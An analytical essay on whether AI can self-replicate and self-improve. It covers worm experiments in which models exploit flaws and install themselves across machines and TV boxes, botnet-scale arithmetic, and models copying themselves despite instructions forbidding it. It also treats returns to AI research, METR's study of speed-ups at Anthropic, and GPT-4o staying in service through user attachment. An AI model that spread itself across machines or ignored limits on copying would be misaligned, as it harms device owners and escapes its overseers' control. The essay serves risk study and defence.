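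This experiment came closer to real self-copying than Palisade's tests of Opus and GPT-5.4. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. Machines without one couldn't run the model, so they ran only the worm's attack program and sent requests to the model on a captured GPU machine. Many of the 20 or so "copies" therefore did not include the model, and defenders who cleaned one GPU machine might also have disabled several other copies.

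Guan and colleagues compare their worm with WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 without using AI. WannaCry spread far faster, but it relied on a fixed set of flaws, so repairing them stopped it. The AI worm could look for another way in. It exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them. The researchers chose not to give it a way to hide, so the experiment doesn't show how far such a worm would spread before somebody noticed it.

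### Fifteen television boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 12, 2026) investigated whether an AI could spread among household devices, most of which don't have a powerful GPU. Zhou and Freeman, who both work at Anthropic, tested different parts of the problem separately.

First, they checked whether cheap devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet, for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across the boxes. Each box did its part of the calculation and passed the result on. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes.

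The researchers set up the TV boxes themselves, but in another test an AI had to do the installation on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got a Llama model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which reportedly included a Mac and a PC with a gaming graphics card. People who install models at home often spend hours on this step, because each type of machine needs different software. An AI also has an advantage over an ordinary worm here, because it can read an error message and try something else.

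The Qwen model succeeded more often when it could read notes from earlier attempts. Its success rate was 45% in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in later ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the research. Nobody had retrained the model, so a population of copies might get better at spreading just by passing on advice. Letting it consult the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference, apparently because the small model failed to ask useful questions.

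The best-known result comes from a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy its files across, get a model running on each and start the next generation. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model tested could complete the whole cycle. Smaller models could do many of the steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

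Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at self-copying by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate. A model of that size could run on a group of TV boxes, so in principle it could copy its own weights onto them.

The test was also much easier than a real attack. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits that Zhou and Freeman acknowledged. The imitation devices accepted commands without a login, so the success rate is an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was too large for those devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout.

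### Whether any of this was self-replication

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiments had shown no self-replication, hacking or agency. As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers had used their own software to launch the AI programs, told the programs to spread, and left the machines open. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index notes that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

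Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 didn't replicate itself. It installed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters while GLM-5.2 stayed on its own server, and turning that server off would have stopped the whole process. He is also right that it didn't have to hack anything. His point about instructions seems weaker, because an AI that spreads when told to is still able to spread.

The table compares the experiments on these points.

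| Experiment | Model in charge | What it installed | How it got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | Llama and Qwen | Itself | It stayed on one computer |
| Palisade Research, 2026 | Qwen | Itself | Through flaws that researchers had added |
| Palisade Research, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | Through flaws that researchers had added |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | A model that fits on one GPU | Itself where there was a GPU, otherwise only the attack program | Through flaws that researchers had added |
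| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | A Llama model | Without a login |

In these experiments, small open-weight models broke into badly protected machines and copied themselves there, provided the machines had suitable chips. None of the experiments showed a model doing this on cheap household devices, or a leading closed model copying its own weights.

### What two million devices could do

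Suppose an AI did take over a great many TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman worked through an example based on Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices that had more than 2 million of them at its peak, many of them cheap TV boxes. If each copy of the model needs 15 boxes, the number of copies is

2,000,000 / 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

At the speed of the experiment, their combined output would be

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens per second

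华尔街见闻 gives a higher total of 80,000 tokens per second, which it says equals the output of about 40 Nvidia H100s, a common chip in AI data centres. Each copy would have to run at 0.6 tokens per second to reach that total, so the original estimate may assume somewhat faster devices. At the same rate per chip, 52,000 tokens per second would equal about 26 chips. Both totals amount to a few dozen chips at most, while the largest AI companies run hundreds of thousands.

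The number of copies can make an AI sound far more powerful than it is. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At 0.39 tokens per second, one copy would need between 3 and 30 days for such a task. All 133,000 copies together could do the work of roughly 190 to 1,900 people working around the clock, if a model this small could do the tasks at all.

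Some jobs suit 133,000 slow copies better than they suit 40 fast chips, such as watching 133,000 places at once or sending a message from each. Hijacked devices can also do harm that requires very little thought, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stops working, but criminals already do this without AI. For difficult intellectual work, an AI would gain much more from a small part of one data centre, but it would have to deal with an owner who watches the machines and pays the bills.

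### How fast copies spread and how fast people remove them

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), by the security company Red Code, reports estimates of 28 to 51 hours to prepare devices with the small Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. Much of the delay is probably because the model runs slowly. At 0.39 tokens per second, 71 to 150 hours is only enough time for about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens.

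Growing from one device to 2 million takes about 21 doublings. If every device prepared one more in the time that Red Code reports, and nothing went wrong, the 21 doublings would take about three and a half weeks at the fastest rate and about 19 weeks at the slowest. People would have time to respond, but only if they noticed early, because half of the devices would be infected in the last doubling.

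Defenders don't have to find every copy at once. What matters is how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it:

R = L / T

Here L is the average time a copy survives and T is the time it takes to make another copy. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose a copy needs three days to make another. If copies survive for a month on average, each leaves about ten successors. If they survive for only two days, each leaves two thirds of a successor on average, so 1,000 copies would fall to about 17 after ten generations.

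Defenders can reduce L by watching for unusual traffic, since a network operator can easily spot a TV box that suddenly sends several gigabytes to its neighbours. They can increase T by making devices harder to enter, for example by banning weak default passwords, as Britain has done. But Kimwolf's size suggests that hijacked TV boxes often go unnoticed for a long time, because few people check what their TV box is doing. An adaptable AI might also move to another type of device once defenders protected the first.

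### Copying without an instruction

In the main tests by Palisade, the Toronto team and Anthropic, researchers told the AI to copy itself or spread. These tests measure ability, but they don't show that an AI would copy itself without being told to. This is only limited reassurance, because a criminal could give the same instruction as easily as a researcher.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models copy themselves without being told to. The researchers gave 21 models an online service to manage on a group of computers. In one scenario, the number of users rose and the model had to keep the service's response time below 50 milliseconds. It could start extra copies of the service with a single command, but its instructions didn't mention copying. In another scenario, the service faced the threat of termination. The researchers counted how often each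 model made more copies than the task required.

More than half of the models showed what the researchers consider a pronounced tendency to make too many copies of themselves. In ten trials of the scenario with rising demand, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters made too many copies every time, OpenAI's o4-mini did so six times, and three versions of Claude never did. The Qwen model made 66 copies in total, while each version of Claude made 20 and still completed the task every time. Two other Qwen models made excess copies less often when they reasoned step by step first.

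It would be a stretch to call this an urge to reproduce. The models had permission to start copies, and starting some was the right way to do the job. The copies were replicas of a service and can't have included the weights of Claude or o4-mini, which their developers keep secret. A model that starts six replicas when two would do may simply be careless.

More worryingly, some models copied themselves even when the instructions ruled it out. Zhang and colleagues repeated the first scenario with four models and told them not to use any of the group's computing resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies, and o4-mini made them in two trials out of ten, down from nine. But one of the Qwen3 models still made copies in nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten, although it never made more than the task needed. The ban conflicted with the job of keeping the service fast, and those two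 models usually put the job first.

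## Evidence on AI improving AI

Copies of an AI can do only what the original could do, but self-improvement produces a more capable model, whose copies can do the next round of research faster. This is the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. Whether it speeds up or stalls depends mainly on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

### The condition for speeding up

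Let S be an AI's capability and R the total amount of research that has gone into it. A simple model connects the two with one number, r, the returns to research:

S ∝ Rʳ

If total research doubles, capability doubles r times. Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to S. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the AI doing that research is twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

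2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24, 48 |
| 0.63 | 1.5 times | 12, 18, 27 |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 12, 8.6, 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6 |

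Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Even when progress slows, the AI keeps improving, and two or three doublings might matter a lot.

With r = 2, the model fits an endless series of doublings into about 41 months, so it must stop being accurate before then. One reason, which Ord (2026) gives in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the "generation time", the time it takes to go around the loop once, falls rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but with r = 2 the sixth doubling takes only about two months. Developers can make some improvements after the main training run, which is quicker but not instant. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, so a limit on the generation time doesn't rule out very fast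 progress.

### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort in three areas of AI, then compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency, meaning how much less compute a newer program needs to reach the same performance. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. For computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the intervals start at 0.7 and 0.4, so r could easily be below 1 in those areas.

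Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out how fast AI would progress if AI took over all AI research and nothing else held it back. Starting from a recent estimate that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, they calculated that progress would be ten times faster than today within about 17 months.

Their model also has a parameter for how much the pace rises when the number of researchers doubles. The average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates implies a 2.6-fold rise, which is suspiciously high. Researchers tend to duplicate each other's work, so twice as many should be at most twice as productive. Assuming exactly twice as productive gives the simple model above. With the same average r of about 1.4, the tenfold increase then takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the size of r is a much bigger uncertainty.

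The estimates of r may be too high, because compute was growing quickly during the years they cover and some gains that look like better software may have depended on bigger computers. They may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, because language models have borrowed important ideas from computer vision.

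Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another method, based on OpenAI's staff and computers. They divided the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, giving compute about two thirds of the weight and staff one third:

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold. The available data are clearly too weak to tell us whether the loop would speed up.

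It is also unclear how well software efficiency represents capability. If a model needs half as much compute to run, its owner can run twice as many copies, but they are no more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would probably achieve little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models better technology as both increasing the research done per unit of compute and reducing the number of research tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, more copies can't make up for the tasks that AI can't do at all.

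A loop that speeds up might still run out of improvements. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient after AI automates AI research. That would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Nobody has come near these limits, so the range mainly reflects how little is known about them.

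### Eight times as much code

AI companies can observe part of the self-improvement loop directly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

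Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A comment on an essay by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, suggests another reason for caution. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the engineer's output. An eightfold increase in code would mean either that coding used to take at least seven eighths of the day, or that people now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. As an example of such extra code, Anthropic says Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that one engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

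In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) objected to a similar staff survey in the company's February risk report for several reasons, including its sample size, its framing, and how hard it is for people to judge how much AI helps them.

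In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a very rough estimate of the gain that AI progress would need to keep accelerating without more staff or computers. By their estimate, Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A fourfold gain for staff, which they consider very likely an overestimate, would correspond to only 9%. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

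All of Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders can't inspect. The company is well placed to know how its engineers work, but it also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is useful.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR had much better access when it studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over 11 weeks, its staff examined internal test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

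According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

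The result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data: other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

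Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it described the important redactions as far as it could.

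Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up also differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of the company's August risk report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure was plausibly higher than twofold. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

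The study is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't measure r, because a company can double its pace by handing more tasks to AI even if r is below 1. Once AI did every task, the pace would start to fall unless the company kept adding computers. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but arguments about a decisive advantage usually depend on a much longer period.

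### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss is another measurement, and it doesn't depend on tests that models might have practised for. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower figure is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures for its models, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes developers will use such figures to set shared safety standards.

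Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. OpenAI's models might also improve more easily on that code than on other writing.

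The sudden change may have little to do with AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to train larger models, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The model it released around March 2026 falls at the bend in the curve. If this is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. An acceleration that lasted through 2027 would be harder to explain this way.

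Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Loss can apparently also shift without a matching shift in capability. Techkoll (2026), in the Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, says that two capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a long answer, which a test of predicting text doesn't measure.

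### Knowing what to try

AI research involves choosing experiments as well as running them, and AI is much better at running them. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

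Claude also did well on an open research problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

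Models do worse when nobody has given them a score to raise. Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals, and that people remain better at judging which problems are important, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. The company isn't sure that today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement, but thinks AI might eventually gain it, as it has gained other abilities it once lacked.

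Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. For 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model can therefore be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes even if it isn't fit to run the project.

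Anthropic replies that brilliant ideas are rare in AI research anyway. It says that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. That account of progress seems to fit much of the field's recent history. But if people still have to choose the direction and check the results, the time they take limits how much AI can speed up the whole process (Amdahl's law). Anthropic says that reviewing code has already become a bottleneck.

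### Too few computers for experiments

A million AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. If each experiment occupies a large computer for a week, extra researchers would mostly wait. Ho and Whitfill adjusted their estimates for a case in which research effort grows but the supply of computers doesn't. Under their assumptions, this divides r by three and brings all the central estimates below 1. The highest falls from 1.9 to 0.63, and the table gives 12, 18 and 27 months for that value.

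This adjustment assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far it might do so. If thinking is a good substitute for compute, more AI researchers can keep progress going by planning fewer and better experiments. Otherwise, the amount of compute eventually limits how fast progress can go, however many researchers there are.

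Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. This helps if small experiments remain informative. But better software also makes the next leading model effectively larger. If a useful experiment must always be a certain fraction of that model's size, researchers gain nothing. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data count against an explosion in that case. They also note that researchers can already predict some results from very small tests and might learn to predict more.

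Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, fitting a year of progress into about 12 days. The example relies on one common assumption about how well thinking replaces compute. Limited compute could therefore prevent runaway growth and still allow a very large jump.

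### Data from outside

An older objection is that clever algorithms soon stop helping because an AI needs new information. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as in the table when r = 1. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes roughly linear, and each doubling takes about twice as long as the last, as it does when r = 0.5.

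Benthall argued that recalcitrance would rise because intelligence depends on prediction. He used Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(H) is the hypothesis's probability before the data arrive. An AI could apply the rule more accurately until it made no errors, and calculate faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve P(H) without data, since P(H) is by definition what it believes beforehand. Its only other way to improve is to get better data, which requires interacting with the world. Benthall concluded that self-improvement through algorithms alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion, though he called the argument "not a decisive" one.

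Benthall identifies real limits but doesn't show that AI is near them. If software efficiency can double in 4.5 months, existing programs must be far from perfect. An AI can also compare two designs by testing how well each predicts text it has already stored, so it can improve its starting point on new problems without collecting more data. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Benthall's argument is stronger for subjects such as biology, where the missing facts have to be collected from cells.

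Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, develops this point for modern AI. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have only descriptions of the work. Training on those is like learning chess from commentary without playing. A group of AIs shut in a data centre could raise their scores on tests of business or politics, but they couldn't tell whether they were getting better at either. Even in programming, on one popular test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

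Reed thinks more efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because the necessary data often don't exist yet. For example, customers haven't yet made the choices that determine what they will pay for a new product. Reed compares the isolated AI to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning, but his plans are usually useless within minutes of meeting real opponents.

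In the same example, Reed would presumably play much better after a hundred games, and an AI that learned quickly could likewise improve soon after it left the data centre. Reed answers that researchers couldn't develop such a fast learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But today's companies have customers who bring them new problems every day. As models have become better at predicting text, they have also improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity together, so at least some skills carry over. Reed's argument is therefore more convincing against a sealed-off AI that becomes superintelligent at everything than against a company that improves its models while selling them.

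### Improvement inside a box

These objections suggest that a boxed AI would improve itself very unevenly. It could improve most in subjects where a computer can check the answer, which is one reason AI has recently done so well in mathematics.

| Skill | What tests an attempt | Where the test happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | A proof-checking program | Inside the box |
| Making programs faster | A clock and a set of known answers | Inside the box |
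| Designing better language models | Prediction of stored text, and problems with known answers | Inside the box, with enough compute |
| Persuading a particular person | That person's reaction | Outside |
| Growing cells | A laboratory | Outside |
| Running a company | Customers and competitors | Outside |

An AI that improved only in the first three rows could still become dangerous once it had wider access, because it can practise finding software flaws on a computer. It would be much less likely to develop a superhuman ability to manipulate its keepers, unless its conversations with them gave it enough practice.

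Self-improvement also needs permission. An AI that only writes text can suggest a better training method, but people have to run the code, supply the computers and decide to use the resulting model. An AI with access to a computer could make small gains by itself, as the Qwen worm did by reading notes from earlier attempts. Training a new leading model takes months on a very large number of chips, so the owner of those chips can refuse to let them be used.

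So far, developers are mostly giving that permission. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and pass each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning or by using the wait to find better training methods. A limit on one stage of training could therefore slow self-improvement without stopping it.

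## What deployed AI systems have done

The developers who let AI do their research have also let it affect much of the world outside their offices. These cases involve stakes that experiments leave out, but nobody controlled the conditions, so causes are harder to identify. The table sorts the main cases by how much access the AI had.

| Level of access | Case | Effect | Who carried it out | What limited it |
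|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to a few readers | Proofs in mathematics | Answers to old questions | Mathematicians who read and use them | Readers' time, and no direct practical use so far |
| Text to a few readers | Weaknesses in cryptography | A faster switch to newer encryption | Companies and government agencies | Secrecy, and each organisation's own timetable |
| Text to the public | GPT-4o | A withdrawn model came back for some months | Users who protested | OpenAI later withdrew it again |
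| Text to the public | Russian and Iranian campaigns | False stories in circulation | Human operators and the outlets that published them | Little attention for some of the material, and banned accounts |
| Text that computers execute | Break-ins by agents | Entry into real organisations' systems | The agents themselves | The tasks they were pursuing, and people who eventually noticed |

At the highest level, control of machines that move matter, driverless cars are still the main example.

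### Proofs that wait for readers

AI's most impressive text output so far is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI solved some of them, and people with heavy AI help solved others, including the Riemann hypothesis.

The largest batch of results came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 math problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for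 research at this level.

They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The higher figure would pay 40 mathematicians $100,000 each for a year.

People chose the problems, decided to publish the answers, and sometimes helped with the writing. For another set of ten problems, OpenAI said that people used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

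So far the proofs have mainly affected mathematicians. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Another contributor, Roman Sauer, found that the AI had used one of his favourite tricks to solve two very different problems. Sauer and a co-author had published the trick and another mathematician had extended it, so the AI was building on human work, much as Grace expected AI systems to do.

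In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. He is sure that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas would find uses for them, including practical ones. But people would first have to study 372 papers, unless they let AI understand and apply the ideas for them. Earlier, in August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) noted that submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, and that the value of AI's contributions was hard to judge.

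Unlike other text from an AI, a proof doesn't require readers to trust its author. They can check the argument themselves or have a computer check it, although a person still has to confirm that the computer is checking the right statement. An AI could therefore use proofs to influence people who don't like or believe it, but only about things that can be proved.

### From a finding to an upgrade

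Mathematical results can have practical effects much sooner when something already depends on the mathematics. Encryption relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a faster solution weakens it. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

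AI companies had told the US government first about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced the disclosures. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

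Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed the call the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The next day NIST (2026), the US agency that sets civilian standards, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

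People made each of these decisions. Researchers chose to test the models on cryptography, the companies chose to tell the government and keep the details secret, and officials chose how strongly to word their warning. In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the centre chose to keep its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse also said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

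Most of the engineers who will do the upgrades have presumably never seen the AI's text. They are acting on the advice of agencies they trust, which have seen at least part of the evidence. This is a good example of how a few pages can lead to a great deal of work, but that work depends on the agencies' authority. If an AI sent the same pages to a random company, it would probably get no reply.

Governments were already planning to replace the old encryption because of quantum computers, so the finding added urgency to an existing plan. An order President Trump signed in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the full switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA's new guidance is mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. Nobody knows yet how much sooner most organisations will finish because of the finding.

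Other cryptographic findings by AI have had less effect. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. At the end of November, the company published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the newer encryption. NIST assessed the attack and remained confident in its standards. All three attacks were serious research, but readers had little reason to act on them.

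A spy agency that made the December finding could have kept it secret and used it. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thinks it will remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that an attacker would need considerable resources as well as the idea. On December 3, security experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies have since confirmed weaknesses, but they have not described a way to read other people's messages today.

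Secrecy also did harm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) argues that people are panicking because nobody will tell them which encryption is affected, and that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the AI companies stop their research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks this is unwise and won't work. But if the report is right, officials can still stop a line of AI research within days, at least at companies that cooperate.

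This case counts against claim 1, that an AI which only produces text for people to read is weak. Readers took costly steps because of what a model had found, though they checked the finding first and were pursuing their own aim of keeping secrets safe. There is no sign that the models wanted faster upgrades, so the case shows that text can have large effects but is much weaker evidence of an AI's power to bring about outcomes it has chosen.

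### Attachment and propaganda

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the model, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026 and did not restore it despite further protests.

Users kept GPT-4o in the product for about six more months. Nobody had instructed it to recruit defenders, and it had no plan for staying in service. An AI with such a plan could try to make users fond of it, and a company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to listen to them. Luther survived partly because a prince protected him, but GPT-4o's supporters could only complain and cancel their subscriptions. They didn't control the servers or the weights, so OpenAI made the final decision.

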